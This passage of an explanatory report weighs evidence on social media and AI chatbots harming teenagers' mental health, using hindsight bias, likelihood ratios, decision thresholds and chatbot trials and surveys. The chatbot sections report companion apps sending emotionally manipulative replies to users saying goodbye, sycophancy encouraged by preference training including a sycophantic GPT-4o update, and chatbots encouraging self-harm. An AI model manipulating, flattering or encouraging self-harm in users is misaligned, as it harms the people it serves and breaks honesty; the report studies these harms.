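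| Heavy users later had more mental health problems | Anyone who followed teenagers over time | 2012 | 2019 |
| People who left Facebook for four weeks felt slightly better | Any funder that paid for a trial | 2010 | 2019 |
| Teenage girls blamed Instagram for how they saw their bodies | Instagram | 2019 | 2021 |
| Hiding like counts made no overall difference (reassuring) | Instagram | 2019 | 2021 |
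| Students' mental health worsened when Facebook reached their college | Facebook and the college health association together | 2009 | 2022 |
| Platforms had shown Molly Russell self-harm posts | The platforms | 2017 | 2022 |
| 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had an unwanted sexual advance in a week | Meta | 2021 | 2023 |
| Snap received about 10,000 sextortion reports a month | Snap | 2022 | 2024 |
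| People who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed (Project Mercury) | Meta | 2020 | 2025 |
| Extra use did not predict later symptoms in Manchester (reassuring) | The researchers | 2023 | 2025 |
| Teenagers saw eating-disorder content 2.5 times as often as adults | Instagram | 2023 | 2026 |

Evidence held only by the companies took two to five years to reach the public. The college comparison took the longest, 13 years, because nobody had yet combined the two sets of records, not because of secrecy.

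A list like this makes the harm look easier to foresee than it was, because anyone who compiles one in 2026 already knows that teenage depression rose.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 article) describes the classic experiments. Israeli students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others read a version that also stated one of the outcomes as fact, whether or not it was true.

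Students who read only the passage gave the British a 34% chance of winning, on average, compared with 57% among those who also read that the British had won. Estimates for a Gurkha victory also rose, from 21% to 38%. Across 24 such comparisons, learning an outcome raised its estimated chance by about 11 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Learning the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats. Someone who reads the table today may likewise notice the pictures of thin models and pass over the Dutch messaging survey.

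Fischhoff then gave students an outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates still rose by about 9 points. When he asked students to guess the estimates of people who didn't know the outcome, their guesses were too high by almost as much. This matters in court because jurors deciding what Meta should have foreseen already know what happened to the plaintiff. Roese and Vohs (2012) quote American legal guidance that courts should be aware of the problem.

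Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings. The bias is therefore probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

People also misremember when they became confident. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, participants repeatedly estimated the chance of an outcome as events unfolded. Afterwards they remembered how their confidence had grown, but placed each increase earlier than it had happened. Researchers who say they were worried about Instagram in 2012 may be making the same mistake, so publication dates are better evidence than memories.

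Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Having them explain how things could have turned out differently does reduce the bias. Doctors who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias when they later learned the right one. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a fourth may conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

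It was not foolish in 2010 to think that serious harm from social media was unlikely. The worry about Facebook could plausibly have come to nothing, as the worry about radio had and the Pittsburgh finding mostly had. Social media could also plausibly have done teenagers good. Valkenburg and Peter had survey evidence that confiding online improved friendships, and optimists expected the internet to give children better access to information and make society more equal. Some of the benefits did arrive, since most American teenagers now say that social media make them feel more connected to their friends.

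### How far the signals should have moved a skeptic

A rough calculation shows how much each group of signals should have changed the mind of someone who doubted that heavy social media use raises a teenager's risk of depression by at least a quarter.

The starting probability, or prior, comes from the record of earlier alarms about media. Orben and the older writers she quotes mention worries about writing, novels, the telephone, films, radio, comics and television. Adding video games makes eight. Suppose all eight were false alarms, which favors the skeptic because the evidence on television is mixed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases, adds one to the number of true alarms and two to the total, which gives (0 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 10%.

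The next step is to decide how much each signal is worth. Paté-Cornell, in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, recommends judging a warning by its rates of false positives and false negatives. A likelihood ratio combines the two. It is the chance of seeing the signal if the danger is real, divided by the chance of seeing it if the danger is not real. The calculation multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

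new odds = old odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. The pediatricians' warning of 2011 gets a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, because the warning came from a newspaper's mistake that could have happened whether or not Facebook harmed anyone. The other ratios below are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

| By the end of | New public evidence, with its ratio | Probability |
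|---|---|---|
| Start | Eight false alarms about earlier media | 10% |
| 2012 | Social comparison theory and the magazine experiments (2); Dutch messaging surveys (0.6) | 12% |
| 2017 | Rise in national depression figures (1.5); one-week Facebook trial (1.5); American surveys (2); Facebook's experiment on emotional posts (0.8) | 32% |
| 2021 | Riehm's study following teenagers (1.5); four-week Facebook trial (1.5); similar studies that found no later depression (0.7); Instagram's body-image survey (1.5); its test of hiding like counts (0.8) | 48% |

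A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 2 and by 0.6 gives 0.133, which is a probability of about 12% (0.133/1.133). The signals public by 2012 therefore hardly changed the probability, and most of the change came between 2012 and 2017.

Internal research would have raised the estimate sooner. At the end of 2020, an outsider without the body-image survey or the result on like counts would have estimated 43%. Someone at Meta who had both, and who also gave Project Mercury a ratio of 1.5, would have estimated 58%.

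But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent, and many of these share a weakness. Riehm's study and the earlier American surveys both relied on teenagers' own estimates of their hours, and unhappy homes could have produced both results. Neither Facebook trial had a placebo. If Riehm's study and the second trial added nothing, the figure for 2021 would fall from 48% to 29%, slightly below the figure for 2017. Project Mercury, another trial of the same kind, would also add nothing, so the insider's figure for 2020 would be 29% too. More studies help only if they avoid the earlier ones' mistakes. The UK government's 2025 study examined seven reviews of the evidence and rated only one as high quality.

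Reassuring results can also be misleading. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think the harm may outlast its cause. If it does, hiding like counts from girls who had already spent years comparing theirs would show little about the harm the counts had done. If that test's ratio were 1 instead of 0.8, the 2021 figure would be 53%.

The choice of prior matters more than any of this. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971, including one about the pesticide DDT. He judged 18 (58%) valid. With that prior, the same signals give a probability of 62% by 2012 and 92% by 2021. Comic books are a poor comparison for Instagram, and pesticides may be too. The 58% may also be unrepresentative, because it covers only warnings that became controversial. A reviewer quoted on the publisher's page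 for Mazur's book notes that there is no comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true.

Hindsight may also have inflated the ratios. If it doubled the odds, as in Fischhoff's experiments, then with the 10% prior the corrected figures would be 6% for 2012, 19% for 2017 and 31% for 2021.

### How sure someone has to be before acting

Even a 6% chance of danger can justify a precaution if the precaution is cheap enough. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the net harm averted if the danger is real. Acting gains L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

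p > C/(C + L)

Doctors use the same rule when they are unsure whether a patient is ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of illness above which a doctor should treat as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds the option of a test. A doctor should do nothing if illness is very unlikely, treat at once if it is very likely, and test if the probability lies in between. For social media, testing would mean running a trial, and treating would mean imposing a restriction.

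Suppose a trial in 2010 had cost $500,000. If heavy use caused the whole gap in depression in the earlier example of 1,000 teenagers, it would account for about 250,000 cases among American adolescents. If the trial led to changes that prevented just 10,000 of those cases, and preventing each one is worth $5,000, the benefit would be $50 million. We halve that to $25 million because the trial might miss the effect or nobody might act on the result. After subtracting the trial's cost, L is $24.5 million and the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 24.5), or 2%.

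The other rows in this table use invented ratios of L to C.

| Step | L divided by C | Threshold | When the public evidence passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a trial | 49 | 2% | Before any signal |
| Mute teenagers' notifications at night by default | 19 | 5% | Before any signal |
| Limit under-16s to two hours a day unless a parent objects | 4 | 20% | By 2017 |
| Ban under-16s | 1 | 50% | Not by 2021 |

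So a trial was worth running years before anyone could have justified a ban, and it would have improved every later decision. A good trial on teenagers might have had a likelihood ratio of 4 if it found harm and 0.25 if it did not. Finding harm would have raised the 2012 estimate from 12% to 35%, a larger increase than the next five years of actual research produced. Finding no harm would have lowered it to 3%, and governments could have turned to other causes of depression.

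How probable harm must be to justify a ban depends mostly on what children would lose from the ban. If the harm averted were three times that loss, the threshold would be 25%, and the public evidence would have passed it by 2017. Haidt and Rausch's civil-trial standard amounts to a threshold of 50%, which is right only if wrongly clearing social media is as bad as wrongly blaming it. They think wrongly clearing it would be much worse, so their reasoning supports a lower threshold.

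Their critics think the losses would be larger. Lisbon Council's *The Evidence Gap at the Heart of the Ban Debate* cites an Australian survey by Minus18, an organization for gay, bisexual and transgender youth, in which 82% of respondents said a ban would leave them more isolated. This is a prediction from the people most likely to object, but it concerns the group the National Academies committee was worried about. A ban that many children evade would also prevent less harm, yet still require checking everyone's age.

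### Precaution and the Collingridge dilemma

According to the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a serious harm is not a good reason to delay preventing it. In *A precautionary approach to social media*, Stankov, Tefera and colleagues (2025) argue that the dispute over correlation and causation should not delay protecting young people. In European policy, the principle of proportionality limits precaution by requiring that the costs of a measure not grossly outweigh its likely benefits.

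One argument for precaution is that governments tend to act too late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* points out that the costs of prevention usually come soon and fall on identifiable people, whereas the costs of doing nothing come later and are more widely spread. The first credible warning about asbestos, for example, came in 1898. But the agency chose hazards that turned out to be real, so its examples don't show how often precaution is a mistake.

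In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was unsettled. The count is low partly because they accepted a case only if scientists were highly confident that the danger did not exist. By that standard, the alarm over violent video games would not count as false. False alarms can do more than financial harm. One of the four, the American response to swine flu in 1976, caused some deaths.

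Critics also object that precaution can be risky. Stankov and colleagues, who favor precaution, warn that restrictions could isolate disabled teenagers, minorities and those in remote places. Debating Matters' *Social media should be banned for under 16s* says platforms might make less effort to remove harmful content once children are officially no longer on them. A ban is also untested because none of the 40 randomized experiments in a 2026 review included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog.

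Waiting for better evidence is risky because, as Collingridge argued, a technology is hard to change once its bad effects are obvious. But acting early is also difficult because, he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes much of the difficulty of changing a technology later to groups that develop an interest in keeping it unchanged.

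Social media only partly fit this dilemma. Facebook could not have predicted in 2009 what the like button would do to teenagers, but it could have run a test. The software also stayed easy to change, although the business and the users' habits were harder to change, as the dispute over Instagram's filters and the students who felt stuck on TikTok showed.

Running trials early makes the dilemma less severe because people learn about the harm while the product is still easy to change. Deciding in advance how much evidence is enough to act also helps. Orben and J. Nathan Matias have suggested that laws set a lower standard of evidence than scientists would require for proof, according to Science 2.0 (2025).

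### Direct harms, depression and the national rise

The evidence was sufficient earliest for direct harms such as bullying and sextortion. In the World Happiness Report (2026), Haidt and Rausch call the evidence for these harms "overwhelming", a stronger word than the "compelling" they use for depression and anxiety. Hardly anyone denies that bullying and sextortion injure children, so p is close to 1, and a measure is justified if it prevents more harm than it causes. By 2011, the published evidence on cyberbullying was good enough to justify better reporting tools and faster removal of abusive posts. For sextortion on Snapchat, Snap had enough evidence by 2022 to justify restricting strangers' contact with teenagers, and everyone else had enough by 2024. This does not automatically justify a ban, which should get credit only for preventing harm that narrower measures would miss.

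By 2010, the evidence on depression among heavy users justified running a trial and muting notifications at night. Default time limits became reasonable around 2017, though the evidence then was just short of the 20% threshold if hindsight has inflated the estimates. Whether there was enough evidence for a ban by 2021 depends on the prior, how independent the studies were and how much teenagers would lose from a ban. Reasonable people could have disagreed about all three at the time, and they still can.

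There was not enough evidence in 2021 to show that social media caused much of the national rise in depression, and there still isn't. By autumn 2014, the figures justified a search for causes, but none of the smaller steps depended on finding them. The cause matters most to a government that expects a ban to reverse the rise. If something else caused most of it, the ban will achieve less than the government hopes, and Stankov and colleagues warn that attention to social media could crowd out work on other causes.

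## Chatbots: early warnings, trials and studies over time

A chatbot is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. Warnings that people would become attached to chatbots began almost 40 years before Facebook. Researchers have also run trials of modern chatbots sooner than they did for social media, though mostly with adults who chatted for a few minutes a day.

### Warnings from 1966 to 2024

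Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the chatbot ELIZA in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He had built it as a spoof and was alarmed when people embraced it, according to *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could be alone with it. In a 1976 book, Weizenbaum warned that even brief use of a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people.

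Weizenbaum was right that people would confide in a program that understood nothing. But his evidence was anecdotal, and he did not measure whether ELIZA harmed anyone. Few people had access to a computer then, so few could have come to depend on a chatbot.

By the late 2010s, anyone with a phone could have an AI companion, a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. One of the best known, Replika, launched in 2017. In late 2022, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published a study of 582 Reddit posts by Replika users. They found signs of emotional dependence, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort so much that it distresses the user or displaces other relationships. Some users felt they had to look after the chatbot's supposed needs. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes others who felt guilty about "abandoning"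 a companion by deleting their account.

Also in 2022, Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina published interviews with 14 Replika users. They concluded that distressed people without much company could become attached to a chatbot, which might help their mental health but might also become addictive. Neither study could show how common dependence was, because people who post about Replika or agree to long interviews may be unusually attached to it. But together they were enough of a warning to justify a trial by the end of 2022.

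In her September 2023 *Bulletin* article, Stover complained that few people in health care or technology were asking whether chatbots could damage mental health. She quoted a letter to *Nature* warning that generative AI could make social media more addictive and displace sleep, exercise and time with other people. Much of her article covered other worries, such as chatbots' factual errors and students no longer thinking for themselves, so its forecast of harm to mental health was vague.

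In August 2024, OpenAI warned about its own product in the system card for GPT-4o, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Some testers had written to the model as if they had a bond with it, including one who wrote, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed harmless but that the effects needed study over longer periods. It added that chatbots might help lonely people but might also reduce their need for human contact. Seven months later, OpenAI published a trial with MIT, whereas Instagram's body-image survey had become public only through a leak.

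The OpenAI trial came out a little over two years after ChatGPT's release, whereas the first widely reported trial of quitting Facebook came out 12 years after Facebook's launch. Researchers were slower to study companion apps. A three-week trial of Replika was published in 2025, about eight years after the app became available.

### What chatbots share with social media

Companies that run social media or companion apps usually earn more when people use the apps more. Knox and colleagues note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, explicitly designed it to maximize engagement.

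Some apps also make it hard to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit in which De Freitas and his colleagues found that five of six major companion apps sent emotionally manipulative replies to users who said goodbye. One reply read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such replies kept people chatting longer. Snapstreaks also discourage people from leaving, but a teenager who breaks a streak is at least letting down a real friend.

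Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, point out that companies usually train chatbots on the replies people prefer in short exchanges. People may like flattery in the moment but gain nothing from it over a month, so this training can unintentionally encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Social media feeds that favor whatever people click on have a similar fault.

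Companion chatbots also attract lonely people. According to De Freitas, 90% of 1,006 surveyed students who used Replika were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students.

Some of the older theories about social media apply to chatbots better than others. Social comparison should matter less, because a chatbot does not show a girl pictures of parties she missed. Intermittent rewards probably matter less, since a chatbot replies every time. Displacement could matter more, because a conversation with a chatbot can replace one with a friend. Valkenburg and Peter thought teenagers benefited from confiding online because it brought them closer to their friends. A shy boy may find it even easier to confide in a chatbot, but that won't bring him closer to anyone at school.

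### What is different about chatbots

Other users usually write the self-harm posts that teenagers read on Instagram, but when a chatbot encourages self-harm, the words come from the company's own product. A chatbot company therefore has more control over what its users read, and it can less easily blame anyone else.

A company can also retrain a chatbot within weeks, or restore an earlier version within days, as OpenAI did when its April 2025 update of GPT-4o proved sycophantic. This makes the Collingridge dilemma less severe, but sudden changes can also hurt people. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. In another study that De Freitas describes, users expected to mourn losing their Replika more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. Tallulah Wilson's psychiatrist had a similar concern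 about the loss of her Tumblr account.

Chatbot companies normally have a record of the whole conversation. Molly Russell's family waited years for data on what platforms had shown her, but a chatbot company could look for signs of dependence or suicidal thoughts while someone is still using the product. Doing so would mean searching some very private conversations.

Some users get help from chatbots that they may not get elsewhere. In the survey of students who used Replika, 30 of the 1,006 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Their reports are still a reason to be careful about taking companion chatbots away from people who already rely on them.

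A person can also give up a chatbot without losing touch with her friends, which might happen if she were the only one to quit Snapchat. Trials that assign individuals should therefore be more informative for chatbots than for social media, though they would still miss some effects on other people. For example, a person whose friends all confide in chatbots instead of in her may be lonelier even if she never uses one.

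### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group had expressed a stronger wish for company and someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. The researchers interpreted this wish as a desire to connect with other people, though the questions did not specify people.

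Four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. This is evidence against the claim that most people who try companions find it hard to stop. However, people who join a paid study may not particularly want a companion. Because only 155 people finished the trial, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, several times the size of the effects in the large Facebook trials.

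Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but this did not show up in their scores for social health.

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, Li and her colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*). Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed as a supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

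Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in a journal, but chatting did not reduce their loneliness any more than journaling did. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' messages, but students were more likely to return a person's kindness. Li suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else.

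The researchers stress that the result doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. De Freitas notes that the paired students had briefly met in person first, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. The trial also gave each student in that group someone to text, which an isolated teenager may not have. The trial is better evidence for introducing new students to each other than against letting them use chatbots.

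De Freitas's own experiments were more favorable to AI companions. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up, which may explain why the longer trials found so little effect.

Cachia and colleagues (2026), including De Freitas, reported the most positive result, from a six-week trial of a wellness companion app. College students who received the app had better well-being, were less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who received nothing. But, as in the trials of quitting social media, some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better. The result is also a poor guide to companions designed for romance or role-play, because this app focused on wellness.

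### Trials that compare one kind of chatbot with another

The OpenAI and MIT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, while others spoke to a version with either a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers also asked some people to discuss personal matters and others to discuss impersonal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked.

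Participants became slightly less lonely on average but also spent slightly less time with other people. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the study couldn't show whether it caused either change. None of the assigned differences in voice or topic had a significant effect. An earlier version of the paper suggested that some kinds of use might reduce loneliness at first, and news stories still repeat that claim.

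The trial is best known for another finding, that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so this finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomized. Lonely people may have chosen to chat for longer.

Kirk and colleagues ran a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available AI model, to produce five versions of varying friendliness. The friendliest told jokes, claimed to have feelings and expressed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest avoided all this. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their personal lives or British politics.

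After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew more attached to the friendly versions. They were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in the future. Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of friendliness.

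Friendliness made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety and general well-being. The uncertainty range was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so even an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook in 2020 (0.06) is unlikely. This is good evidence that using a friendlier chatbot for a few minutes a day is neither better nor worse for the average adult over a month, but it is little evidence about people who use one for hours a day.

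People who discussed their personal lives ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics. To find out whether personal conversations did harm or political ones did good, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once. Those who discussed politics had better emotional health than the one-time users, and those who discussed their lives had about the same. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

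The paper's most worrying figure is that 23% of participants showed signs of dependence, meaning that they became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. That figure is hard to interpret, because if the researchers had sorted people only by whether each of the two trends rose or fell, chance alone would have put about a quarter of them in this group. The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version, about one more fell into this group than if they had used a cold one.

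The table lists the six trials that lasted at least two weeks and had a comparison group, including one by Chandra and colleagues (2025) that Guingrich and Graziano summarize.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texting a student, or writing in a journal | Loneliness fell no more than with a journal, and less than with a student |
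| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | No significant difference between versions |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same chatbot | More attachment, no change in mental health |
| Chandra and colleagues | 149 people | 5 weeks | Usual use of AI and the internet | More attachment, but not more dependence |
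| Cachia and colleagues | College students | 6 weeks | No app | Better well-being and less loneliness |

### Teenagers, heavy users and rare harms

None of these six trials was designed to study children or younger teenagers. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, ran an experiment with 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 and their parents, but the participants read two chatbot conversations rather than using a chatbot themselves. Both conversations were about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. The chatbot gave similar advice in each, but in one its replies included lines such as "I've got your back", and in the other they mentioned that AI has no feelings.

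The adolescents more often preferred the friendlier chatbot, while their parents were more likely than they were to prefer the other one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the adolescents rated the friendlier chatbot 3.6 for emotional closeness on average, and the other 2.8. Those who preferred the friendlier chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends and were more stressed and anxious. The researchers say the adolescents found both chatbots similarly helpful, and conclude that a company could make its chatbot less humanlike without making it less useful. But the friendlier chatbot averaged 4.3 for helpfulness and the other 3.9, a larger gap than for trust, so some usefulness might be lost.

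This experiment suggests which teenagers might become attached to a companion, but it can't show what would happen to them if they did. That would take a trial in which they used one for weeks, with parents' consent and careful monitoring.

The six trials also gave people a chatbot, whereas the Facebook trials took the site away from people who already used it. The chatbot trials therefore provide little evidence about people who sought out a companion chatbot and have relied on it for years.

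Trials of this size can also miss rare but serious harms. Suppose a chatbot caused a crisis in one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,000 users would have about an 18% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰). If ten million people used the chatbot, it would cause about 1,000 crises. Case reports are more likely to reveal harm of this kind.

### Studies that follow users for a year

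In a study published in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial with Sam, surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who reported using chatbots more tended to be lonelier later, and lonelier people tended to use chatbots more later. Both effects were small and about the same size. Folk told 404 Media that this suggested a feedback loop, but he cautioned against calling it a spiral because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

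*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. One of the researchers was Robert Kraut, who had led the Pittsburgh studies of the early internet. Users who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. This fits the theory of displacement.

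But the association was tiny. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of reduced contact with people. Heavier use in the first survey did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The association depended on use at the time of the second survey, when the researchers also measured in-person contact and later well-being. They therefore can't tell whether using Character.AI led people to see their friends less or the other way around.

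A harmless chatbot can look harmful because lonely people are more likely to use one. Suppose companions have no effect on anyone. Of 1,000 people, 100 go through a breakup, and half of them start using a companion, compared with 10% of the other 900. Six months later, half of those who had a breakup are lonely, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 140 companion users, 34 would then be lonely (24%), about twice the rate among the 860 non-users, of whom 106 would be lonely (12%).

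The same problem can hide a benefit. Even if companions reduced the number of lonely people from 25 to 20 among users who had a breakup, 21% of all users would still be lonely, compared with 12% of non-users. Adjusting for loneliness in the first survey would not account for a breakup between the two surveys.

A weak association is just as hard to interpret. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed a survey of 467 adults who used AI socially. Those with the closest relationships felt much more cared for by their AI, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. Companions may do little for loneliness, or lonely people may form closer bonds with them and get some relief, so that the two effects partly cancel out.

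Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with a deactivation study in which people who already use a companion chatbot cut back gradually and have their loneliness and time with friends measured every week. A sample of 3,200 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, by the formula used for the Facebook trials. Character.AI has about 28 million active users, so it would need to recruit only about one in 9,000 of them.

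## Chatbots in use: surveys, usage records, case reports and lawsuits

Evidence about teenagers and about people who use chatbots for hours a day comes more from surveys, company records and individual accounts than from trials.

### How many teenagers use chatbots, and for what

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. Of these, 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one every day. More than half of the daily users used one several times a day or almost constantly, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*.

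Most of this use was practical. Pew Research Center found that 57% of teenagers had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun. Fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). But about 21 million Americans are between 13 and 17, so 12% is about 2.5 million teenagers.

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) reports a much larger number. It surveyed 1,060 teenagers of the same ages that spring and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. The survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). That included general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as apps such as Character.AI and Replika.

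The 72% figure for teenagers who have used a companion is higher than the 64% that Pew found several months later for any chatbot. Companions are a kind of chatbot, so the true share can't be larger. The two surveys asked different samples different questions, and some teenagers probably counted as companion users because they had asked ChatGPT about their homework. Axios reported that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", but the figure also includes anyone who tried Character.AI just once.

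Other surveys measured the use of AI for support more directly. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support". According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), one in five adults under 30 got emotional support from chatbots in February 2026.

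| What the survey counted | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion, broadly defined (Common Sense Media) | Ages 13 to 17 | 72% |
| Ever used any chatbot (Scientific American, on Pew's survey) | Ages 13 to 17 | 64% |
| Used a companion at least a few times a month (Common Sense Media) | Ages 13 to 17 | 52% |
| Used a companion for social interaction or relationships (Common Sense Media) | Ages 13 to 17 | 33% |
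| Emotional support (Pew Research Center) | Adults under 30 | 20% |
| Personal and relational support (Rithm Project, in Hopelab) | Teenagers | 18% |
| Used a companion every day (Common Sense Media) | Ages 13 to 17 | 13% |
| Emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center) | Ages 13 to 17 | 12% |

The 33% figure is probably the closest estimate of companion use in the narrower sense, though it also includes conversation practice and role-play. The 72% figure mostly shows how many teenagers have had the chance to become attached to a chatbot.

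None of these figures shows how long teenagers spend chatting. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) reports that Character.AI disclosed an average of 75 minutes a day, while one of its founders put it at about two hours. These are averages for users of all ages, and the company had reason to impress investors. But even 75 minutes is at least seven times as long as people had to chat in the longer trials.

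Blake and colleagues also studied 4,172 users who discussed Character.AI on its official Discord server. Half were aged 13 to 17, and most had created characters. Some used the characters to calm down when upset, some to invent stories and some to try out identities. People who join a company's discussion server are probably among its keenest users, so a typical teenager may use the app differently.

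### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a period of abnormally high energy that can bring grandiose beliefs). The company also estimated that about 0.15% might be too emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

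ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that month, so the estimates amount to 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. These numbers are large, but many people would be suicidal or psychotic even if ChatGPT didn't exist.

In SAMHSA's 2023 survey, 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them was in danger for one week, about 0.03% of adults would be in danger in any given week (1.4% divided by 52). If the danger lasted five or six weeks, the share would be about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's estimate. The comparison is rough, because most ChatGPT users live outside the United States and many suicidal people never mention suicide to a chatbot.

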